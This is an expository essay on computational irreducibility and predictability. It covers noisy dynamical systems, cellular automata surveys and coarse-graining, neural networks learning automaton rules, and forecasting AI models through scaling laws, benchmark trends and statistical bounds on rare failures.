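Braverman, Grigo and Rojas conjectured that noise always removes uncomputable behaviour from systems with finitely many dimensions. Theorem A proves this for the long-run distributions of bounded systems. The conjecture also covers other questions, such as which starting points lead to a particular resting point.

Graça and Zhong (2023), in *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems*, built a rule for which no program can answer that question, even if the rule changes slightly. Their system has three dimensions, so it contradicts the conjecture as worded, but its coordinates can grow without limit. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas had already argued, about an earlier system of this kind, that unlimited room amounts to unlimited memory. The conjecture appears to be still open for bounded systems.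 Graça and Zhong give it some support by proving that the same question is computable for systems in a bounded part of the plane whose overall behaviour doesn't change when the rule changes slightly.

Their construction tolerates disturbances because it stores information as whole numbers and repeatedly corrects values towards them. One of its formulas replaces x with x − 0.2 sin(2πx). If noise has turned a 5 into 5.1, the formula gives about 4.982, and applying it again gives about 5.004. This keeps errors from accumulating, as long as each new disturbance is small enough.

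The unbounded space matters because a longer memory tape needs larger whole numbers. In a bounded space, those numbers would have to sit closer and closer together, and eventually the gaps between them would be smaller than the noise.

### Computers and language models

Digital computers work much like Graça and Zhong's rule. A memory chip treats any voltage near the level for 1 as a 1 and restores it to the proper level, so ordinary electrical noise doesn't change what the program does. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas themselves give a computer with unlimited storage as an example of a system that can carry out any computation despite noise.

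A real computer, like the ring of 100 cells, has limited storage, so its long-run behaviour is computable even without noise. Enough noise to quickly erase the effects of a computer's earlier states would also make it useless. People who want to predict software therefore can't expect physical noise to help.

Language models have another source of randomness. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) classifies neural networks as systems with continuous states that change in discrete steps. Theorems A, B and C cover systems of this kind, so random sampling might seem to be the kind of noise that makes behaviour computable.

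The theorems assume noise that blurs the whole state at every step, which mostly doesn't describe sampling from a language model, because sampling only affects the next token and leaves the existing text unchanged. Suppose a model has 100,000 possible tokens and can read the last 1,000 tokens of a text. At each step it loses the oldest token and keeps the other 999, which can hold about 16,600 bits. By Braverman and colleagues' measure, sampling removes almost none of the model's memory. The model can also make the randomness very small whenever it matters by giving one token nearly all the probability.

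In principle, sampling can still make the beginning of a text stop affecting what a model writes. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and each always has at least a one in ten billion chance of coming next. This is like choosing a token completely at random once every 100,000 steps on average. The argument from the three-state example guarantees that the beginning no longer matters only after 1,000 such choices in a row, enough to replace all the text in the model's context. The probability of that is 10<sup>−5,000</sup>. The beginning may well stop mattering sooner, but the theorem's method gives no useful guarantee that it will. Even this guarantee doesn't apply to the many systems that exclude unlikely tokens or always pick the most likely one.

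The model's finite context window makes its long-run distribution computable with or without sampling. But that distribution describes a text that continues forever, which isn't what most users want to know about. Someone who asks a model for medical advice wants to know what it will write in the next few hundred tokens.

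## Experiments on small programs

Theorems about all programs don't settle how small, ordinary ones behave. One way to find out is to run every program in a family of tiny programs and look at the results. The 256 elementary cellular automata suit this well because there are few enough for one person to look at a picture of each.

### Wolfram's survey

Wolfram's 2002 book begins with this experiment. He started each rule from a single black cell, let it run, and sorted the pictures by eye. He writes that a picture of perhaps 10,000 cells, which fits into a few square inches, is usually enough to judge a rule's overall behaviour. In principle he could have found the main result this way at the start, but pictures were hard to produce at the time, so he tried to manage with fewer.

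In most of the pictures, the row ends up in one colour or a simple pattern repeats. According to Wolfram, about 14% of the rules, or some 36, produce anything more complicated. Of these, 24 produce nested patterns, which come in only three basic forms. The other dozen or so, about 5% of all the rules, produce patterns that look random or irregular in some other way. They include Rule 30 and Rule 110, and some of the others are just mirror images of these two.

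Only a dozen rules produced complicated-looking behaviour, but each is just a table of eight answers, and nobody designed them to be complicated. The survey is good evidence that such behaviour doesn't need a complicated cause. About 95% of the rules did something repetitive or nested, so the survey gives no reason to think that complicated-looking behaviour is normal among simple rules.

More rules look complex when they start from a random row. Rule 90 produces nested triangles from one black cell, but from a random row it produces a pattern that looks like static. Wolfram found in *Four Classes of Behavior* that he could nearly always assign a pattern from a random start to one of his four classes "quite easily".

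This sorting doesn't test whether a rule has a shortcut, and Rule 90 has one even though it produces static. A picture also shows only a limited number of steps. Wolfram shows two other automata after 3,000 steps and says it still isn't clear whether randomness will take over or a simple repetitive form will emerge. When Rule 110 starts from a single black cell, its structures collide for about 2,780 steps, until only one is left and the behaviour repeats every 240 steps. Anyone who has run it that far can predict the rest, even though Rule 110 is a universal machine.

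A pattern can also look random as a whole and still have predictable parts. Wolfram's note *Rule 30* reports that the colours repeat along each diagonal parallel to an edge of that rule's pattern, with very short periods near the left edge. The period there first reaches 8 on the 29th diagonal, 16 on the 400th and 32 on the 87,867th, so a short list of colours is enough to predict a cell near the left edge after a billion steps. On the right, the period reaches 256 by the sixteenth diagonal. Nobody has found similar repetition in the centre column, which is the subject of Wolfram's prizes.

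Statistical tests are more objective than judging by eye, but they can't rule out a shortcut either. Wolfram reports in *How Do Simple Programs Behave?* that many aspects of Rule 30's pattern still pass the standard tests of randomness after a million steps. A good cryptographic generator, such as a squaring generator, also passes them, yet someone who knows the two primes used to build it can compute any later step directly.

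### Trying to outrun every small machine

The computer scientist Hector Zenil has tried to measure the complexity of automata instead of judging it by eye. In 2010 he ran pictures of automata through a standard file-compression program, expecting complicated patterns to compress badly. This separates Rule 30 from the repetitive rules, but it doesn't measure irreducibility. The rule number, the starting row and the number of steps fully describe Rule 30's picture in far less space than the compressed file, but this short description doesn't make the picture any quicker to compute.

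*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) describes a later experiment that looked for shortcuts directly. The researchers ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 2,985,984 with three states and two symbols. They gave each machine the numbers from 0 to 20 as inputs and let it run for up to 1,000 steps on each. The outputs formed a sequence of 21 numbers, with gaps for any inputs on which the machine had not stopped by then.

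They then gave the sequences to a program that searches for formulas behind lists of whole numbers, to fill the gaps. For example, it completed 3, 6, 9, 12, ?, 18, 21, ?, 27, ?, 33, ? with 15, 24, 30 and 36. To check such answers, they ran the machines, usually for up to 20,000 steps but sometimes longer. If a machine stopped with the predicted number, the formula had given the correct result without the long run.

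A correct prediction of this kind shows that there is a shortcut, but a failed one doesn't prove that the machine is irreducible. The formula finder may have missed a shortcut, and Zenil and colleagues admit that any such program will favour some kinds of sequence over others. Some gaps also have no right answer, because the machine never stops.

Zenil and colleagues accept this, and suggest reading irreducibility as a statement about what people know. On their reading, Rule 30 is irreducible because nobody has found a shortcut for it. This makes the claim easy to support but much weaker. It would become false if someone found a shortcut, and it gives no reason to stop looking for one.

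### Predicting a blurred picture

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether a simpler automaton could predict a less detailed version of a cellular automaton's states instead of its exact states. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) reported the first results, and *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) reported a longer study.

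1. Choose a number N and cut the row into blocks of N cells. With two colours, a block has 2<sup>N</sup> possible states.
2. Choose a projection, which gives every block state a single new colour. At least two states must get the same colour, so that some detail disappears.
3. Look for a new rule that acts on the projected row. Running the original rule for N steps and then projecting must give exactly the same row as projecting first and then running the new rule for one step.

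If the two routes always agree, anyone who needs only the projected colours can run the new rule from the start instead of the original.

Checking this takes a finite amount of work. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so a block's state after N steps depends only on that block and its two neighbours. Together these have 3N cells and 2<sup>3N</sup> possible colourings. If the two routes agree for all of them, they agree for every starting row and for as long as the automaton runs. Zenil and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they object that it remains open whether predictions of this kind hold for all starts and any number of steps.

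Rule 184 is a good example of a program for which a less detailed description might be useful. It is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, where a black cell is a car and a white cell is an empty space. At each step a car moves one place to the right if that place is empty, and otherwise it waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The result is an automaton with three colours, which shows where the traffic jams are without tracking individual cars.

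### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

Their best-known reduction turns rule 146, which looks random, into rule 128, which is trivial, and it has a short proof. Rule 146 makes a cell black if the three cells centred on it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black, and white otherwise. Starting from a random row, it produces a pattern that looks like noise. Rule 128 makes a cell black only for 111, so every black stretch loses one cell at each end per step until it is gone.

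We group the cells into blocks of three, and the projection maps a block to black only if all three cells are black. We need to know when a block will be black after three steps of Rule 146.

- Suppose three neighbouring cells are black now. The five cells that determined them one step earlier must have read 111, 100 or 001 at each of three overlapping places.
- If the first three cells read 100, the next place starts with 00, so it must read 001. The last place then starts with 01, which isn't on the list.
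- If the first three cells read 001, the next place already starts with 01, so this fails too.
- If the first three cells read 111, the next place starts with 11 and must also read 111, and so must the last.

So three black cells in a row can come only from five. By the same argument, those five came from seven, and those seven from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start, which is Rule 128 acting on blocks. Blocks of two wouldn't work, because 11 can also come from 1001.

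This reduction is exact and provides a large shortcut. A block will be black after 30 steps only if the 63 cells around it were all black at the start. In a random row, the chance of that is 1 in 2<sup>63</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>19</sup>. From a random start, the blurred picture therefore goes almost completely white within a few steps, while the noise in the original picture continues. The reduction predicts exactly how long large black regions survive, but it shows only that the noise rarely contains three black cells in a row.

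Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can drop. Some details die out after a few steps, so dropping them doesn't change the long-run behaviour. Others keep affecting the cells forever but never affect the projected colours. In Rule 146, for example, changing a single cell inside a white block can start a difference that spreads without limit, but the projected colours stay the same. A projection can turn a complex rule into a simple one only by dropping this second kind of detail, and whether that detail matters depends on what one wants to know.

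### What the score of 240 means

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a reduction for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some from each of the four classes. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirrored and colour-swapped versions. They suspected that limited computing power was the reason, but didn't know whether it was something deeper.

The score is weaker evidence than it seems that complex rules are predictable once we stop asking for every detail, because it includes reductions like this one for Rule 110. Under Rule 110, no row of cells ever turns into one containing 01010, as checking the 128 ways to colour seven cells confirms. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of five cells and colour a block black if it reads 01010 and white otherwise. Whatever the starting row, the blurred picture is then completely white from the first step on, so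 it follows Rule 0, which turns every cell white.

The prediction is correct, and it guarantees that one pattern of five cells will never appear in a universal machine after the start, but it predicts nothing else about the machine. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this kind of predictability trivial, but they value it as proof that an irreducible rule can have predictable aspects.

A rule has a reduction of this kind if there is some block it cannot produce, which is true of 226 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 30 can produce every block. Of these, 14 are additive like Rule 90, or become additive when one swaps the colours of their output, and their algebra provides a reduction. In Rule 90, for example, keeping only the left cell of every pair gives Rule 90 again. The remaining 16 are the same 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no reduction.

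Rule 30 has no forbidden block because changing the colour of a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour. You can produce any row by choosing the two rightmost cells of the earlier row freely, then working leftwards and picking each cell to give the result you want. Rule 154 has the same property with left and right exchanged, though Wolfram classifies it as a simple, class 2 rule. So the score of 240 mostly reflects which rules have forbidden blocks, which has little to do with how complex a rule is. The individual reductions, such as those of Rules 146 and 184, are much better evidence than the total.

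Rule 110 also has reductions that discard very little information. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge two of the 64 block states, because the difference between them soon disappears. With blocks of 12, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 states, or 28%, but describing one of the remaining 2,965 still takes 11.5 bits, compared with 12 before. The reduced automaton keeps all of Rule 110's long-run behaviour, so it is just as hard to predict.

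They point out that forbidden blocks could speed up a simulation. After 21 steps, so many blocks of 21 cells can no longer occur that a table of the remaining cases would be only about 3% of the size of the full table. But the full table has 2<sup>63</sup> entries, so the smaller one would still have about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Even a table small enough to build would speed up the simulation only by a constant factor.

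Looking for a less trivial example, Israeli and Goldenfeld used a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves some entries of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, the automaton reduces to one in which nothing ever changes. The reduced automaton shows where three kinds of permanent structure stand, but it omits the computation around them, which is the reason to run the original.

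### Larger blocks

Blocks of N cells have 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup> projections onto two colours, so trying every projection quickly becomes impractical. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to stop at blocks of four when looking for reductions from one elementary rule to another. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven, which have about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> projections, on an ordinary laptop by borrowing methods from SAT solvers. Their program colours the block states one at a time, works out which other colours each choice forces, and backtracks as soon as two of them conflict.

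They found 56 reductions that the earlier search had missed, all with blocks of five or six. Blocks of seven added none. This may mean that the list of reductions between elementary rules is nearly complete, but Song and Grochow have not proved this, and larger blocks could still yield more.

Israeli and Goldenfeld expect that almost every automaton has a reduction if the blocks are large enough. The table for blocks of N cells has 2<sup>3N</sup> entries, but the original rule's eight outputs determine all of them. The tables for large blocks are therefore very orderly, which makes it easier to find a projection that works. At a block size of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a reduction to two colours, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules.

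They tested the idea on 10,000 random rules for each number of colours and block size they tried. As the blocks grew, the share of rules with at least one forbidden block approached 100%. But a forbidden block guarantees only the trivial reduction to Rule 0, so they also looked for better reductions. They generated random rules whose tables varied in how orderly they were, and required projections that assign each colour to half of the states. Again, nearly all the most orderly tables had a reduction. This supports their explanation but does not prove it. A projection that splits the states evenly may also still leave out everything of interest.

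### Is irreducibility a poor choice of variables?

The physicist Didier Sornette draws a much broader conclusion from this work. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he calls Wolfram's message misleading and argues that irreducibility "is not absolute" but reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. He gives the example of the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature follow the simple law pV = nRT.

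People who call a system unpredictable have often asked about the wrong variables. The gas law, for example, predicts pressure, which engineers want to know, but not the position of a particular molecule, which hardly anyone wants to know. It works because the effects of a huge number of molecules average out. The effects of bits in a computer program often don't. Changing one bit can change everything the program does afterwards, so averaging over the bits would discard the information that matters.

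The known reductions of Rule 110 either leave its complexity intact or remove almost everything. They don't support the claim by Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, that the rule becomes relatively simple and predictable from the right coarse-grained perspective. Good cryptographic generators, if they exist, are even harder to predict this way. Without the seed, someone who chose better variables could predict only that half the output bits would be 1s in the long run.

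Israeli and Goldenfeld argue for a narrower conclusion, that irreducibility is a bad measure of a physical system's complexity because physicists rarely want to know the exact state. Their experiments support this, as long as someone checks in each case that the coarse description contains information worth having.

### Neural networks that learn the rules

People can also search for a way to predict an automaton by training a neural network. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each cell's new colour depended on five cells, instead of three as in Wolfram's rules, which gives about 4.3 billion possible rules. Burtsev tested the network only on rules that it hadn't seen in training. The network received ten successive rows of 20 cells, without the rule, and had to predict a later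 row.

Random guessing would get half the cells right. The network got 96% right when predicting the next row, 80% when it had to skip one row, and less than 75% when it had to skip two or three.

Burtsev also trained a network that received the rule along with the rows. It was nearly perfect for the next two rows but still only about 75% accurate when it had to skip two or three, so not knowing the rule wasn't the main problem. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the one before. Predicting one step took at least two layers, two steps took four, three took seven and four took ten. So the networks seem to have been applying the rule repeatedly internally and to have run out of layers. Training the network to state the rule as well as the later row raised its accuracy for the longer skips to about 85%, so some of the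 drop came from the training method.

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used a stricter test. Each network saw eight frames and had to predict all 512 cells of the next eight without an error. The grid was 8 × 8 cells with opposite edges joined. A cell's new colour depended on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours were black, so a rule specified the new colour in each of 18 cases. There are 262,144 such rules, including Conway's Game of Life.

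A standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filter everywhere on the grid, got 96.3% of the cells right on rules it hadn't seen, but completed only 18.9% of the rollouts. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed fewer than one in 100 million, so the errors must have been clustered. This is expected, since one wrong cell can cause errors in neighbouring cells at the next step. The two percentages describe the same predictions but give very different impressions of how predictable these automata are.

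A small transformer completed 25.8% of the rollouts. Guo and Liu then gave it each cell together with the 3 × 3 patch around that cell in the previous frame. This added only 704 parameters to a network of about 166,000 and raised its completion rate to 99.9%. Another design, with about 2,600 parameters, completed every rollout.

The patch helped because it put each cell's situation in the same place as its outcome one frame later. A model can predict a cell by searching the earlier frames for a cell of the same colour with the same number of black neighbours, then copying what that cell turned into. The original transformer had all the information it needed to do this, but it rarely learned to connect a situation with its outcome.

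So the successful networks had learned the rule without being told it, and were running it one step at a time. This wasn't a shortcut, because they still had to go through every frame, and they did far more arithmetic for each one than a program that looks up the answer in the table.

Guo and Liu trained one kind of network on rolling billiard balls and, separately, on the Game of Life. The network could generate all eight frames together, refining them over several rounds, or finish each frame before starting the next. For billiards, 99.2% of rollouts were correct when it generated the frames together and 100% when it generated them in order. For the Game of Life, generating the frames in order raised the share of correct rollouts from 42.2% to 99.9%. A ball's position and speed are enough to calculate directly where it will be several frames later, but the network had no such formula for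 the Game of Life. When the Game of Life frames were two steps of the rule apart, generating them in order still gave 99.1%. When they were four steps apart, the network failed on most rollouts either way.

These results are consistent with the automata having no shortcut, but they are weak evidence for it. Training finds what is easy for a particular network to learn, and a network of fixed depth might miss a shortcut that a mathematician could write in one line. It would help to know whether a network trained on Rule 90 learns to jump 1,024 steps ahead, because Rule 90 has a known shortcut for doing so.

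### Which programs count as "most"

In surveys like Wolfram's, the share of rules that look complex depends on the family of rules. About 5% of the elementary rules produce irregular patterns from a single black cell. There are 2,187 rules in which cells can have three colours and a cell's new colour depends only on the total of its own and its neighbours' colours. According to Wolfram, about 85% of these end up quite regular and the other 15% do not. There are 64 rules of this kind with two colours and a neighbourhood of five cells, and Wolfram's note *Code 10* reports that 13 of them, or 20%, show randomness.

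The share of complex rules also depends on the starting row. In 1984 Wolfram sorted 32 of those 64 rules by their behaviour from random rows, and put 18 of them in the two complex classes. The share can rise from a fifth to more than half without either count being wrong, because several of the rules are like Rule 90, which looks random only from a random row.

Larger rule tables tend to give more complex behaviour. Wolfram's explanation is that random-looking patterns produced by some entries tend to spread and take over the whole picture, and a larger table is more likely to contain such entries. A researcher can therefore raise or lower the share of programs that are complex by choosing a family with larger or smaller tables.

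The share of complex rules can change even within a single family, depending on how the rules are drawn. Israeli and Goldenfeld made rule tables by choosing the first few entries at random and calculating the rest from the preceding entries with a randomly chosen formula. When the formula used only a few entries, the tables were orderly and most of the rules behaved simply. When it used more, the tables were closer to random and more of the rules were complex. All the rules belonged to the same family, and only the odds of drawing each one changed.

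Zenil and colleagues say that any order for listing programs is arbitrary, so they avoided choosing one by running every machine of a given size. They still had to make other choices, such as what kind of machine to use and when to stop. The busy beaver census also covered every machine of its size, but it instead measured how hard it was to prove what each machine does on a blank tape.

Sornette and Osorio appeal to a theorem that seems to avoid such choices. Almost all long sequences are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the sequence itself. They conclude that a system chosen at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability 1. But the theorem concerns the length of a description, not the time needed for a prediction. Rule 30's pattern has a very short description and no known shortcut for predicting it. A program that stores a million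 coin tosses and prints them in order has an incompressible output, but anyone with a copy of the program can look up the last toss without printing the others.

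## Forecasting AI models from scale and from tests

Companies train AI models rather than picking them at random from all possible programs. The largest training runs cost so much that companies want to know what they will get before they pay, so researchers have spent years learning to forecast large models from small ones. Some of these forecasts are very accurate, but few users care about the quantity that researchers forecast best.

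### Scaling laws

That quantity is the training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

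The loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the cost of having a finite model and a finite amount of text.

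Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and got E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the predicted loss falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 16% instead of 14%.

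To find the constants, researchers train many small models and choose the values that best match the losses. The fit is easy to get wrong. A fit from 2020 implied that companies should increase parameters much faster than text, but the 2022 fit implied that the two should grow at the same rate. Companies that followed the 2020 fit trained their models on too little text.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame much of the trouble on poor choices of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers pick before training, such as how much each training step changes the network. They fitted the law on models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. It appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

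Even a careful fit goes wrong if extended too far. Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates of the law, each from 128 training runs at each of four sizes. The estimates agreed near the data, but their values of E varied widely, and E makes up most of the forecast for a very large model. When they compared two network designs, the design that performed better at large sizes depended on whether each had its own E or both shared one.

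### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known success is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. Those forecasts were good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Outsiders could not check these results, since OpenAI made the predictions in private and chose which ones to publish.

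Marin, an open research project, now publishes its forecasts before the runs finish. Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters came within 0.2% of the final loss, using 1/300 of the run's computation. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that a later model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of its forecast, and that a run with 535 billion was matching its forecasts after a couple of weeks. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of that model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that also measures how well a model predicts text. Training was due to finish on 1 December 2026.

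An error of 1% matters because the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in computation was only about 6% in the example above. An error of 0.2% is about a thirtieth of that gain, and an error of 3.5% is more than half of it.

*Skaling* (2026) tests several scaling laws on 112 expensive training runs after fitting them only to cheaper ones. A new formula had an average error of 0.60%. The standard Chinchilla law's error was nearly four times as large, and it reached 3.47% for models with a near-ideal balance of parameters and text, the ones companies most need to forecast. These runs were already complete, so this is a weaker test than Marin's. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the range of the data, so forecasters tend to be overconfident.

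Still, a scaling law is a shortcut. It predicts one coarse feature of a computation of about 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, using a few tenths of a percent of that compute, and nobody derived the law from first principles.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A company can know its next model's loss without knowing whether the model will be able to add five-digit numbers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, which they called emergent. On multi-digit arithmetic and dozens of other tasks, scores stayed near zero or near chance as models grew, and then rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the curve.

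Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

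A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model must get all of them right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q<sup>50</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 13% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
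| 0.99 | 61% |

As the left column rises by nine percentage points, the right column rises more than a hundredfold. Someone who gave the weakest model 100 attempts at the whole task would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Marin's small models show the same effect. Their scores on standard tests stay near chance while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve steadily. Marin's forecasters therefore predict those probabilities first, then use results from other models to convert them into scores.

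This reply to Wei and colleagues is right about the cause of many jumps, but the jumps still matter. Someone who uses a program for a 50-step job needs all 50 steps done correctly, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and it does jump. Forecasting that score also requires a very precise estimate of accuracy per step. If a forecaster expects 0.98 and the true value is anywhere between 0.97 and 0.99, the success rate on the whole job may be anything from 22% to 61%. Forecasts for real tasks must also account for models that correct their mistakes, which will do better than the table suggests.

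### Which skills can researchers forecast?

Better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. On some of the others, performance falls as models get larger, or falls before it rises.

Forecasters do well when they control most of the conditions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from small models that took 1% as much computation to train. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* argues that a simple law predicts test accuracy directly from the training budget. It tested this on models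 with up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of text to parameters fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to forecast scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.04%, which is 38% lower than that of the usual scaling curves.

Loss is a good guide to skill when the models being compared were trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result that such models have the same skills whenever they have the same loss, whatever their size or design. But companies keep changing their training text, and the relationship then no longer holds. They also train models further after the initial training on text, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems, which can greatly improve skills without changing the loss that scaling laws predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that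 the scores attainable with a given amount of initial training have stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning.

OpenAI has since published the losses of its own models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so even a perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's loss would have explained almost nothing about why it was more useful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

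### Steady trends and sudden results

Averages over many skills are easier to forecast than single skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of benchmarks into one capabilities index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The trend since April 2024 had been about 15 points a year, so extending it from GPT-5 would have given a forecast of about 166.

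Over nearly the same period, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems of July 2025 and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the change in problems can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

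The two results are consistent because of how the index works. Epoch assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its general capability rises. The score stays near zero while the benchmark is too hard, then climbs quickly and levels off near 100%. If the curve is steep, 17 points of steady progress can take a score from near zero to near 100%. Scores on different benchmarks climb at different times, so the average rises smoothly. But someone worried about one dangerous skill needs to know when the curve for that skill will climb, and they can't learn that from the index.

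Human forecasters have a mixed record. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of four benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%. Their forecasts were also too low for a broad test of knowledge, but too high for a test of image recognition.

People who follow the field closely have done better since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. But in a 2026 report on what experts and superforecasters think about the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially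 underestimating progress.

### What a clean record of tests allows

Once a model is finished, anyone with access can test it directly instead of forecasting from smaller ones. But if testers run it 10,000 times and never see the behavior they are worried about, they still need to estimate how often it might occur.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. This chance falls to about 5% when pn is 3, so if the failure rate were above 3/n, all n trials would succeed less than one time in 20. After n trials without a failure, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

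The limit for 10,000 clean trials is 3 in 10,000. A model used a billion times could then fail 300,000 times without contradicting the tests. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone don't establish that. Testers would need about three billion clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses.

The rule assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies widely but supports only weak conclusions. Knowledge of a system's structure can support stronger ones. The busy beaver volunteers could prove that a machine would never halt because they understood its structure, and some researchers hope to estimate how often rare failures occur from a network's weights instead of by sampling. The rule also requires testers to recognise every failure they see.

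### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from the same number of queries if they measure how likely each query was to trigger an unwanted behaviour, even when it didn't. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

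Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the worst query in 100 has a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of triggering the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10<sup>−3</sup> chance. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 10<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. The testers may never have seen the behaviour, but they would have good reason to expect it once enough people use the model.

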